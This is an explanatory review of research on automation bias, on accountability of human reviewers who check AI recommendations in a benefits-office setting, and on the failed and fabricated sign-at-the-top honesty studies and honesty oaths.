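| Session | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
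| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI verdicts accounted for most of the increase in errors, and keeping them on file seems to have added a little. The difference between kept and deleted results was tiny in absolute terms, and it was significant for false alarms but not for missed cancers. Six radiologists took part, but the analysis left out one who had doubted the cover story and had not noticed what would happen to the results. The other five read four mislabelled cancers each, so the gap in missed cancers, 33.0% against 26.7%, amounts to about one reading out of twenty. The gap in false alarms is about two out of forty. The session with the box always came last, so familiarity with the images may account for some of its better results.

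Bernstein and colleagues attribute the difference to liability, because agreeing with the AI looks safer when its verdict is on record. If a radiologist overrules a saved verdict of "abnormal" and the patient turns out to have cancer, a lawyer can show a jury that the software flagged it. If nobody saved the verdict, the lawyer can attack only the radiologist's own reading. The record therefore makes her accountable for disagreeing with the AI rather than for being right.

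If this explanation is right, the effect should be stronger for false alarms than for missed cancers, because a needless scan is usually easier to defend than an overlooked tumour. The two gaps were about the same size, but five radiologists are too few to test this. The radiologists also faced no real lawsuits, and in every session they believed that two researchers would compare their performance with their colleagues'.

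The finding complicates the case for storing the system's recommendation beside the caseworker's signature. An appeal judge needs that record, but if caseworkers must give reasons only when they override the system, only their overrides leave a record of their reasoning. Requiring reasons for agreements too would reduce the incentive to agree.

Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, found a larger shift towards the machine among people who had to report to an outsider. Their 410 online participants estimated the value of a house that they imagined owning. Some were deciding whether to sell it, and others were stating its value on an application for a business loan. After writing down a first estimate, they saw one from an estate agent or an algorithm, always 6% lower than their own, and could revise. The researchers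 measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. When participants had no information about the algorithm's accuracy, the average weight was 0.53 among sellers and 0.72 among loan applicants. Someone who started at $300,000 would have seen the algorithm's figure of $282,000 and finished at about $290,500 as a seller or $287,000 as an applicant.

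Loan applicants also reported slightly more concern about justifying their use of the advice (3.82 against 3.44 on a 7-point scale). Aghazadeh and colleagues think people turn to an algorithm under such pressure because it looks objective. In a follow-up with 101 people, 54% preferred the algorithm to the agent when the goal was an "objective" estimate, against 37% when the goal was an "accurate" one. This difference fell just short of significance.

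Without accuracy information, loan applicants apparently gave the estate agent's estimate about the same weight as sellers did (0.58 among applicants and, judging from the reported averages, about 0.57 among sellers). This supports the idea that the algorithm was easier to defend. If applicants had instead been nervous about overstating a value on a legal document, and welcomed any lower figure, they should have moved further towards the agent's estimate as well. However, the researchers had not predicted the result. They also did not measure whether the final estimates were any closer to the truth, so the extra reliance on the algorithm may have been sensible. Telling people that the algorithm was accurate 90% of the time raised its weight among sellers to 0.65 but left it almost unchanged among applicants, at 0.70.

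### Who supposedly wrote the draft

People also take cues about responsibility from how an organisation describes its software. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 human resources and finance managers, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart. The researchers then gave managers five job descriptions or budget documents with built-in errors to review and sign off. Managers in the same field saw the same documents, but the researchers attributed them at random to an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. Managers had 20 minutes to review all five, according to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

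On average, labelling the author an "AI employee" instead of an "AI tool" had no significant effect on any of the main outcomes. But it did have significant effects among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their organisation charts. With the "AI employee" label, these managers assigned about 9 percentage points less of the accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. The share of errors they caught fell by 7 points, or 16%, from what must have been about 44%. They also asked for additional review 22 points more often.

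Because the researchers assigned the label at random, this is better evidence than a correlation between feelings and checking. But it comes from a subgroup of at most 290 people divided among three labels, after the full sample had shown no effect. The label could also have reduced checking in some other way, such as by making the draft seem more finished. And if a manager misses more errors but sends the document to a colleague who checks it, the colleague may still catch them.

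The managers had to sign under every label, so their formal role was always the same. Telling a caseworker on a form that the decision is hers may therefore achieve little if the same screen introduces the system as a colleague who has "completed" the case. People who have a formal power to refuse also may not use it. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants who could select only one action were free to reject it, but did so in 22 of 700 decisions.

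### Responsibility compared with information

The experiments differ in how much they told people about the system's mistakes:

| Experiment | What people learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka's training | The two kinds of error, how to prevent them, and an order to verify | Fewer commission errors, no change in omission errors |
| Kupfer and colleagues, warning | How the system works, that similar ones err, and to check all relevant information | More checking on some measures, no better choices |
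| Vicente and Matute | How often the AI errs, or that AI can err | Fewer wrong suggestions followed |
| Kupfer and colleagues, responsibility | A legal duty to verify, and questions to come | No significant increase in checking |
| Le and Kunz | To verify thoroughly, and that a manager would review | More felt accountability, only an indirect link to accepting errors |
| Bernstein and colleagues | That the AI's result would stay on file | More false alarms |
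| Aghazadeh and colleagues | That a lender would see the estimate | More weight on the algorithm |

Informing people about the system's errors has had better results than telling them they are accountable. The experiments in the first three rows gave people a reason to doubt the recommendation, and in each one people checked more or followed fewer wrong suggestions. The experiments in the last four rows told people about a duty, an audience or a record, and none gives clear evidence of fewer errors. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed so much. The accountable students in the flight simulator are also an exception, since they made fewer errors. But the researchers had warned them that the aid could fail and shown them which instruments were always right, so accountability gave them a motive to use information they already had.

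Even the helpful warnings were vague. Nobody told the recruiters that the dashboard could miss an academic title, which would have pointed them to one of the three mistakes. An office that has studied its own system's failures can be more specific. Instead of "You are responsible for this decision", the caseworker's form could say "The system sometimes counts the same pay slip twice. Compare the dates." But she may then sign once the dates look right and miss a different problem, such as the letter about the baby.

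A form could also both name the known faults and tell her that she will answer for the result. No group in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment read both texts, so it cannot show whether a warning works better on people who also expect to explain themselves.

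## Setting the terms: to whom, when, and for process or outcome

An office that plans to question the caseworker about her files must also decide who will question her, when to tell her, and whether to judge her by how she decided or by whether she was right. These choices can determine whether accountability helps. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research and found that accountability reduces bias under some conditions and increases it under others. They concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if they believe the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how they reached the decision.

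*The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017) quotes Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of this research, as saying that most forms of accountability "do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice".

### An unknown audience, and thinking before committing

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested two of the conditions together. They asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some participants expected their answers to stay anonymous. The others expected to justify them in a taped conversation with another participant. The researchers described this person as a liberal to some, as a conservative to others, and gave the rest no description. Some participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before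 marking their opinion on a scale, while others marked their opinion first.

Coders then scored the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who saw only one side of an issue got a 1, and someone who recognised two sides without connecting them got a 3.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first | Opinion, thoughts first (7 = most liberal) |
|---|---|---|---|
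| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 |

Accountability led to significantly more complex thinking only among people who wrote down their thoughts first and did not know their audience's views. These people could not simply choose the answer their listener wanted to hear, so they tried to anticipate objections from any direction, which Tetlock and colleagues call "preemptive self-criticism". The improvement was modest, since even this group's average complexity score was well below 3.

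Among people who had already marked an opinion, accountability made thinking simpler. Changing their minds would have meant contradicting an answer that their partner was going to see, so they looked for reasons why they had been right. Both groups knew from the start that they would be accountable, so the experiment shows the effect of committing before thinking. Learning about accountability late also leads people to collect justifications, but the experiment does not show that effect. By contrast, accountable people in an earlier experiment on a legal case remembered the evidence better than others and no longer gave too much weight to what they had read first (described in Tetlock and Boettger, 1989, *Accountability*).

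This means it is better to warn the caseworker on Monday that she will be questioned on Friday than to audit last month's files without notice. It also means that if a form asks for her reasons after she has clicked "approve", she is likely to defend the decision she has already made.

### An audience worth answering to

People who think an audience has no right to question them may treat its questions as an attack. They may then assert their views more strongly or stop trying, according to a review by Tetlock that Beck quotes. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, cite experiments in which close monitoring that signalled distrust made people less creative and less trustworthy. Those experiments did not measure how carefully people check a recommendation, but they are a reason to be careful about tone. Patil and colleagues note that changing one or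 two words can turn a request ("we ask that you explain") into a demand ("you will be required to explain"), although researchers have not yet established how much such changes matter.

The audience's knowledge matters because an uninformed audience cannot tell a good reason from a bad one. Someone who has never read the benefits rules will accept a caseworker's explanation that "the income was above the limit" whether or not it is true. If the questioner knows that the system sometimes counts a pay slip twice, the caseworker has to be ready to say whether she checked for that error.

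People also prepare for the questions they expect, so it helps if the audience cares about accuracy, as in the flight-simulator experiments. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) observe in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* that an audience that valued funny explanations would get them.

Holding people accountable for how they decided can help by letting them admit that a decision is turning out badly. Someone who will be judged only on results has a reason to keep putting money into a failing project in the hope of rescuing it, while someone who can defend her method is freer to stop. Patil and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment by Simonson and Staw in which accountability for the process reduced the tendency to keep investing in a failing project.

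### Conformity and irrelevant details

In the experiment on political opinions, participants who knew their audience's views shifted their own towards them. Those who wrote their thoughts first averaged 5.49 on the liberalism scale if they expected to meet a liberal, and 4.37 if they expected to meet a conservative.

People who gave their opinion first did not shift significantly toward their listener's view, but those who had time to think did. Tetlock and colleagues had expected both groups to shift, because they thought shifting was a quick way to avoid effort. The people who shifted seem to have used the time to see the issue as their listener would. If so, extra time offers little protection against the influence of a known audience. A caseworker who knows that her supervisor trusts the system could spend longer on a file and only become better at explaining why the system is right.

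Accountability can also lead people to use information they should ignore. Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 students to predict the grade average of Robert, a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants also read details, such as how often he played tennis, that at least 80% of people in a pretest had judged useless for predicting grades. The researchers told everyone that the university's average grade was about 3.0 and that they should predict this figure if they had no useful information.

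| Average distance of prediction from 3.0 | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant details | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and further evidence pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Study hours and evidence pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The irrelevant details made everyone's predictions less extreme, but among accountable students they almost eliminated the effect of the study hours. One participant decided that Robert was emotionally unstable, and so likely to get poor grades, because he had never dated anyone for more than two months. A second task, on whether a psychotherapy patient was likely to be a child abuser, gave similar results.

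The accountable students made bolder predictions when the further evidence agreed, so caution alone does not explain their behavior. They tried to use all the evidence they had, whether or not it was relevant. Some may have assumed that a researcher would have a reason for mentioning Robert's tennis. A caseworker may just as naturally assume that every document is in the file for a purpose. If she expects to be questioned about her decision, she may read meaning into the tone of a covering letter and overturn a correct recommendation. In the inequality for when review is worth having, accountability could then raise *f*, the share of right recommendations she overturns, as well as *c*, the share of wrong ones.

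### Advertising professionals

Most of these experiments used students and strangers. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) recruited staff from several advertising agencies for a simulated meeting about 12 advertisements. They first judged each advertisement privately, then saw market research and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Brown varied how useful the research was and whether people expected to answer for their predictions.

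When they were accountable, account managers and researchers gave the market research more weight, while their creative colleagues gave it less. Brown attributes the difference to the people each group answered to. The first group's supervisors tend to favour numbers, while those in creative departments tend to favour empathy and personal judgement. The same split could appear in an office where caseworkers and fraud investigators sign the same statement. Caseworkers whose manager wants short queues would lean towards accepting the system's recommendations, and investigators whose manager wants more fraud cases would lean towards suspicion.

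The professionals coped better than the students with poor information. When the market research was of little use, accountable professionals relied more on their own judgement, so experience may protect people from being distracted by irrelevant details. Accountability also made the professionals more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate, whereas it had made the students in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment less confident. An office therefore cannot tell from a reviewer's confidence whether accountability has improved her judgement.

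### Judging the process or the outcome

*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), a chapter on American intelligence analysts, sets out the case for both process and outcome accountability. An analyst can reason well and still be wrong because of an event nobody could have foreseen. Punishing her for it is unfair, and it teaches analysts to go along with the consensus or to insist that a failed forecast was only "off on timing". Process accountability avoids this by judging her on whether she used good methods. A caseworker judged this way would not have to answer for a mistake she made because a family had concealed its income.

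But process accountability can become a formality. Analysts may put their effort into looking rigorous, and reviewers may approve one another's work as a favour. If the caseworker's office counts how many documents she opens, she can open each one for a second without reading it.

Outcome accountability leaves people free to find methods outside the guidelines. It also protects dissenters, because an analyst whose superiors call her reasoning deficient still gets credit if she turns out to be right. But people can manipulate the score. When the food company Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings had grown since the previous year, managers shifted the timing of shipments and prepaid for services, at a cost to the company. Analysts could raise their accuracy scores by adding easy questions. A caseworker scored on how many of her decisions are reversed on appeal could approve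 every doubtful application, because families appeal only rejections.

Managers do not necessarily choose between process and outcome accountability based on evidence. Patil and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which managers preferred outcome accountability for people they distrusted. Liberals wanted it for companies' compliance with equal-opportunity rules, and conservatives wanted it for schoolteachers. When managers learned that people had cheated on an outcome measure, they blamed the measure if they trusted those people and otherwise asked for stricter measures.

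Process accountability has mostly outperformed outcome accountability in laboratory experiments, but Patil and colleagues doubt that the results carry over to organisations. In most of the experiments, people held accountable for their process did not know which procedures the evaluator preferred, and this uncertainty may be why they thought harder. Organisations usually publish the procedure they want, so people can satisfy the evaluator by following it, even when it is poor.

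### Ten months of forecasting

Chang and colleagues compared process accountability, outcome accountability and a mixture of the two over a much longer period. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to groups in a forecasting tournament, funded by a US intelligence research agency, that ran from August 2014 to June 2015. Participants gave probabilities for up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015, and could update their forecasts as events unfolded.

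All three groups took the same 90-minute course on good forecasting. The outcome group's scores then depended only on accuracy. In the process group, half of each person's score came from behaviour that had accompanied accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated the person's written reasons for usefulness and for how well they applied the course. The hybrid group's scores gave equal weight to accuracy and process.

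Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gives and what happens. If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance and it occurs, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, an even guess between two possibilities scores 0.5, and the worst possible forecast scores 2.

| Accountable for | Brier score of the group's averaged forecasts | How often a written reason led a reader to change a forecast |
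|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The process group's averaged forecasts were significantly worse than those of the other two groups. Among individuals, the gap between the process and outcome groups was only 0.018, and it was not significant on a second measure of accuracy. The gap was absent on early questions and appeared on later ones, which suggests that outcome accountability helped people learn from their results. Individuals in the hybrid group did about as well as those in the outcome group.

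Process accountability made people better at explaining themselves. Readers changed their forecasts more often after reading the process group's reasons, but the average improvement per change was about the same whichever group wrote the reasons. A reviewer with persuasive reasons has therefore not necessarily made a better decision, and an appeal judge should still check the documents.

In a separate comparison, outcome-accountable forecasters had much better Brier scores than unaccountable ones (0.28 versus 0.41), but Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were not well matched. The unaccountable forecasters also received no feedback, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of accountability from that of feedback.

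A benefits office also usually lacks feedback. The forecasters who answered for outcomes received an accuracy score about three times a month. If the caseworker wrongly rejects a family and the family does not appeal, she may never learn of the mistake. Her work is also more predictable than world politics. Chang and colleagues suggest that process accountability may work best where standard practices are tightly linked to good results. Comparing an income figure with the pay slips is such a practice. She could reasonably answer for making that comparison in every case, and for her accuracy in a sample of cases where the office knows the right answer, for example because it planted the errors.

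### When checking pays the reviewer

Even an accountable caseworker may lose by checking, if the chance that anyone traces a mistake to her is small. Suppose that *p* is the chance that the AI's recommendation is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *q* the chance that someone traces a missed error to her, and *L* what she personally loses if they do. If *c* now stands for what a check costs her in time and effort, checking pays when

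*p* × *d* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Take a system that is wrong in 2% of cases, a check that finds 70% of errors, a 10% chance of tracing and a personal loss of $2,000. The expected gain from a check is 0.02 × 0.7 × 0.1 × $2,000 = $2.80. If the check takes eight minutes and she values her time at $30 an hour, it costs her $4, so she is better off signing without looking. The figures are invented, but they show how the incentive responds to changes:

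| Situation | Expected gain from a $4 check |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of tracing | $2.80 |
| 30% chance of tracing | $8.40 |
| 30% chance of tracing, but the AI is wrong in only 0.5% of cases | $2.10 |
| 30% chance of tracing, and each override costs her $400 in her supervisor's disapproval | $2.80 |

With the original error rate, checking becomes worthwhile once the chance of an error being traced passes about 14%. A more accurate system weakens the incentive, because most checks then find nothing. In the last row, each error she catches saves her an expected $600 but costs her $400, so the expected gain from a check is 0.014 × $200, or $2.80. An office could triple its audits and get no more checking if it also penalised overrides.

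The formula leaves out the family's loss. If a wrong rejection costs a family $3,000, a check is worth 0.02 × 0.7 × $3,000 = $42 to them on average, far more than the $4 it costs her. She has no financial reason to count that $42, but many caseworkers would count it anyway. The model also omits professional pride, boredom and the likelihood that she knows *p* and *q* only vaguely. A caseworker who takes pride in her work may check every file even at a financial loss, and a poorly designed requirement could weaken that motive by suggesting the office does not trust her.

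Doubling the penalty has the same effect in the formula as doubling the chance of tracing, but in practice a harsh penalty can make people defensive. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. Checking more files is therefore safer than threatening a larger penalty.

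### Choosing the caseworker's audience

A supervisor known to want fast approvals is the wrong person to question the caseworker, because she knows what he wants to hear and has little reason to think he cares whether the income figure is right. If he asks about a file only after a complaint, she will also have already committed to her decision.

A better choice would be someone from the appeals or quality team, who knows the rules and has no target for closed cases. He could tell the reviewer on Monday that he will pick ten files at random on Friday, including some where she agreed with the system, and ask her what she compared in each.

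The auditor's views will be hard to conceal. Participants in Tetlock's experiments expected a single conversation with a stranger, but a caseworker who meets the same auditor every Friday will learn within a few months which answers please him. Rotating auditors would slow this. She may also assume that management wants her to follow the system because management paid for it, and no choice of auditor will change that assumption unless the office can point to overrides it has welcomed.

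## Wording and placing the signature: the failed sign-at-the-top effect and what followed

An auditor who questions the caseworker about a file will probably start with the statement she signed, so the office has to decide what that statement says and where it goes on the form. For much of the 2010s, the best-known advice was to put the signature at the top, so that people would promise to tell the truth before filling anything in. The advice came from *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012), which its journal retracted in 2021 over fabricated data.

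### The original experiments

The paper reported three experiments. In the first, 101 people, most of them students, had five minutes to solve 20 number puzzles and earned $1 for each one they solved. They then went to another room and filled in a form modelled on a US tax return. On it they reported their earnings, which the researchers taxed at 20%, and their travel time and costs, which the researchers reimbursed. Participants had no reason to think anyone could check their earnings, but the researchers used a hidden code to match each form to its worksheet and see who had lied.

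One version of the form had a statement at the top for people to sign, saying that the return was correct and complete to the best of their knowledge. A second version had the same statement at the bottom, and a third had no statement. The second experiment, with 60 people, compared only the top and bottom versions. Participants earned $2 a puzzle and paid 50% tax on their earnings.

| Reported results | Overstated their earnings | Average travel expenses claimed |
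|---|---|---|
| First experiment, signed at top | 37% | $5.27 |
| First experiment, signed at bottom | 79% | $9.62 |
| First experiment, no signature | 64% | $8.45 |
| Second experiment, signed at top | 37% | $3.23 |
| Second experiment, signed at bottom | 63% | $7.06 |

Shu and colleagues argued that signing your name draws your attention to yourself and your moral standards. In their view, people who sign first have those standards in mind when they could cheat, but a signature at the end comes too late, after people have already lied and found excuses for it. To test this, they gave people in the second experiment word fragments that could be completed as either ethical words, such as "moral", or neutral ones. People who had signed at the top made 1.40 ethical words on average out of a possible three, compared with 0.87 for the others.

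The third experiment took place at a car insurer in the southeastern United States, which asked customers for their current odometer readings. Customers had a reason to understate them, since people who drive less pay lower premiums. Every form carried the words "I promise that the information I am providing is true", with a signature at either the top or the bottom. Across 13,488 forms, customers who signed at the top appeared to have driven an average of 26,098 miles since their last reading, and those who signed at the bottom 23,671. The difference of about 10% suggested that an insurer could recover at least $48 a year per car by moving the signature from the bottom of the form to the top.

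### Governments try it

Governments around the world spent time and effort putting the finding into practice, according to *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by the original five authors and two colleagues. The US tax agency and at least one large insurer adopted the method, according to The Conversation's *Exposure of faked dishonesty study makes me proud*.

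The best-known success was a trial by the US General Services Administration. Companies that sell to the federal government through the agency pay a fee, which is a percentage of the sales they report. The agency randomly assigned more than 18,000 vendors to the existing online form or a new one that opened with a signature box and a promise that the information was true and accurate. *Signature Honesty*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that median reported sales were $445 higher with the new form, and that the government collected an extra $1.59 million in fees in one quarter of 2014.

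The two figures are hard to reconcile. If each of the 18,000 vendors had reported $445 more in sales, the fee would have to be about 20% to raise $1.59 million. If the fee was lower, most of the money came from a smaller number of vendors with much larger differences, and a few big sellers can move such a total by chance. Kristal and colleagues note that the result was published without further statistical information.

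It is also unclear what the trial compared. APS describes the old form as having a signature at the end, which would make this a test of moving the signature. Kristal and colleagues write that the standard procedure had no signature prompt, in which case the trial compared signing with not signing. The distinction matters because moving a signature and adding one have had quite different results.

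In another trial, a local authority in the United Kingdom compared signing at the top of a form with signing at the bottom and found no significant difference in tax collection. A trial in Guatemala added a pop-up signature prompt before an online tax form that everyone also signed at the end, and the extra signature did not raise collection either.

### The replications

Ariella Kristal, Ashley Whillans and Max Bazerman, who was one of the original authors, were studying whether people cheat more online than on paper when they began to doubt the effect. They ran five experiments with 4,559 people in total. In one, participants rolled a 12-sided die twice and reported the total in exchange for lottery tickets. In the other four, they unscrambled words for money. Some words had no solution, so anyone who claimed to have solved more than the possible number was lying. Signing a truth statement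 before reporting, rather than after, made no significant difference in any of the five experiments.

These experiments differed from the originals in ways that might have mattered. For example, people expect to sign a tax return but not a form about dice. So the three researchers invited the other original authors to join them in repeating the first tax-form experiment as closely as they could, with 1,235 people. They registered their analysis in advance and recruited enough participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.1 standard deviations. The original effect on overstated earnings had been 1.05 standard deviations.

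The new difference was 0.04. Signing at the top did not significantly change how many people cheated, how much they overstated their earnings, or what they claimed for travel. Cheating was common enough for signing at the top to reduce it, since 56% of the people who signed at the bottom overstated their earnings.

While preparing the paper, the researchers also looked again at the insurance data and found that the two groups of customers had differed before the experiment began. Earlier odometer readings averaged 75,035 miles among customers who later signed at the bottom and 59,693 among those who signed at the top. This gap was more than six times the effect reported in the original paper. The researchers suspected that the insurer had not assigned the forms at random, and they put the data online.

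### The fabricated data

A group of anonymous researchers downloaded the file and found a bigger problem. In August 2021 they published the evidence with Data Colada, a research methods blog by Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons.

Most people drive a moderate distance and a few drive a great deal, but in this file every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was equally common. The file listed 1,339 customers who drove between 45,000 and 50,000 miles and none who drove more than 50,000. People who write down a mileage by hand often round it, and many of the earlier readings in the file ended in 000, but the new readings had no excess of round numbers. A random number generator would produce the flat distribution, the sudden stop and the lack of rounding.

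The earlier readings for customers' first cars were split evenly between two typefaces, with 6,744 in Calibri and 6,744 in Cambria. The Cambria entries looked like copies of the Calibri ones with a random number of up to 1,000 miles added. Each of the 22 Calibri customers with four cars had a Cambria "twin" whose four readings were all slightly higher, and only the Calibri readings showed signs of rounding. None of a million simulations produced two groups this similar by chance.

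Data Colada concluded that someone had duplicated half of the customers and invented all of the new readings, but the data could not show who. Dan Ariely of Duke University was the only author in contact with the insurer, so the blog named Ariely, someone in his laboratory, and someone at the company as the three possibilities. The journal retracted the paper on 13 September 2021, according to Many Co-Authors' *Paper #100*, a page where the authors record who collected and held the data.

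In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, the bloggers Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) examined the spreadsheet from the first tax-form experiment and pointed to eight rows with duplicate or out-of-sequence participant numbers. These rows were among the most extreme in their groups, and all of them favoured the hypothesis. Excel keeps a hidden record of the order in which it calculates formulas, and moving a row doesn't change that record. Participant 7 appeared in the spreadsheet among those who signed at the bottom, but the record placed them between participants 3 and 10 in the no-signature group. The bloggers inferred that someone had moved rows between groups by hand. They identified Francesca Gino, then a professor at the University of North Carolina and later at Harvard, as the only author involved in collecting and analysing the data.

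### Where the two cases stand

Ariely denies fabricating the insurance data, but none of the paper's authors disputes that the data were fabricated, according to Inside Higher Ed. The insurer, The Hartford, told NPR in *Did two honesty researchers fabricate their data?* that the alterations happened after it gave Ariely the data. In *About the investigation of my work*, a statement posted with Duke's approval, Ariely (2024) wrote that the university's investigators found no evidence that he had falsified data or knowingly used false data, but determined that he should have done more to keep faulty data out of the paper. Duke has repeatedly declined to confirm or describe the findings, according to *Data Colada Accuses Duke's Dan Ariely Of Tampering With Data* (Ethier, 2026).

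In September 2026, another journal retracted Ariely's 2002 paper on deadlines and procrastination after a replication failed and Data Colada reported new evidence of tampering. Ynetnews' *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation* (2026) notes that the retraction does not establish who, if anyone, altered the data. Ariely agrees that the data are unreliable and says he is not sure how it happened, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026).

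Gino also denies the allegations against her, which cover at least four studies. She sued Harvard in 2023, and the university revoked her tenure in 2025. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims without a trial (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). The judge stressed that he had not decided whether she committed misconduct.

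Later that month Gino asked him to reconsider her claim for breach of contract, arguing that he had applied the wrong standard (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). Harvard's counterclaim, which alleges that she gave the university a falsified dataset in her defence, is still pending, as is its request for sanctions over evidence it says she destroyed.

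### What failed and what did not

The replications show that moving a truth statement from the bottom of a form to the top does not make people more honest. They provide much less evidence about whether signing has any effect at all. Everyone in the direct replication signed somewhere, because the researchers left out the original experiment's unsigned group.

Shu and colleagues claimed that signing at the bottom was no better than not signing, but that claim rests on the same spreadsheet in which someone appears to have moved rows between groups. In the dice experiment by Kristal and colleagues, people who signed nothing cheated about as much as those who signed, but this was a weak test of whether signing helps. Two fair rolls average 13, and participants reported about 14.6, so cheating raised the average by only 1.6. Based on the reported figures, a difference between two groups had to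 exceed about 1.1 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect an effect even if signing prevented half of the cheating.

In a 2024 note on Many Co-Authors' *Paper #24*, Nina Mazar, another of the original authors, describes a puzzling pattern in the wider research. Experiments that compare signing before with signing after find no difference, and nor do field experiments that add an early signature to a form people already sign at the end. But several experiments that compare signing before with no statement find less cheating, although another such experiment, on university exams, found that the pledge increased it.

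If signing early reduces lying and signing late works just as well, then signing late should reduce lying too. It may do so, but by too little for the few direct comparisons to detect. Or people who know they will have to sign may already behave as if they had. In the tax-form experiments, the form fit on one page, so everyone could see the signature line before writing anything. Mazar suggests that differences in the tasks and texts may also explain the pattern.

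The caseworker's office therefore need not spend money on moving the signature line. There is better evidence on the separate questions of whether to have a signed statement at all and what it should contain.

### Honesty oaths

An honesty oath is an explicit promise to be honest, made before the opportunity to lie. Witnesses take one in court, and Dutch bankers take one about their conduct at work. The largest test of such oaths is Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues' *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2025). For the study, 44 researchers proposed and selected 21 oaths. Then 21,506 people in the United Kingdom and the United States played an online game in which they could earn more by evading tax. Each took one of the oaths or none. Ariely and Mazar are among the study's several dozen authors.

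Ten of the oaths significantly raised tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. Chance alone would produce about one significant result among 21 comparisons, so the oaths as a group clearly had some effect. The best one nearly halved evasion, which implies that evasion without an oath was under 20%. Its true effect is probably a little smaller than measured, since the largest of 21 measured effects tends to be partly due to luck.

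The other eleven oaths made no significant difference, even though researchers who study dishonesty had chosen them. When the team asked experts and laypeople to predict the results, neither group picked out the most effective oaths, although the experts came closer. An office's lawyer or manager therefore probably cannot tell which of two draft statements will work just by reading them.

Other experiments have found smaller or less certain effects. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports an average reduction that would lower the share of liars from 50% to about 44%, though in one of the experiments the oath increased dishonesty. The oath worked equally well whenever people took it, which is consistent with the failed sign-at-the-top effect, and small changes to its wording made no difference. Zickfeld and colleagues did find that wording mattered, perhaps because their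 oaths differed in substance rather than in a phrase or two.

*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* describes a game in which one player sends another a message that may be a lie. When the researchers offered senders an oath to sign, the share of dishonest messages fell from 56% to 41%, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The share of people who were honest in both rounds more than tripled, a clearly significant increase. The oath affected lies that hurt the other player much more than lies that benefited both.

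### Signing on paper or on a screen

A caseworker today signs by clicking a box, which may mean less to her than writing out her name. The replications offer only indirect evidence on this. In the dice experiment and one of the word experiments, Kristal and colleagues had some people report by hand on paper and others by typing online. Signing first did not reduce cheating either on paper or online.

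So the original effect did not fail merely because later researchers moved it onto a screen. But the comparison was between early and late signatures within each medium, so it cannot settle whether a handwritten signature makes people more honest than a typed one. The gains in Zickfeld and colleagues' tax game came entirely from people online, which at least shows that a promise can affect behaviour without being handwritten. An office that records the caseworker's name from her login gets neither a handwritten nor a typed promise, because she does nothing that could remind her of one.

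### From lying to inattention

In all of these experiments, people know the truth, such as how many puzzles they have solved, and can earn money by hiding it. A caseworker who approves a wrong recommendation usually does not know that it is wrong, either because she did not look or because she looked and trusted the system. Reminding her to be honest would not help her notice, for example, that the system had counted a pay slip twice.

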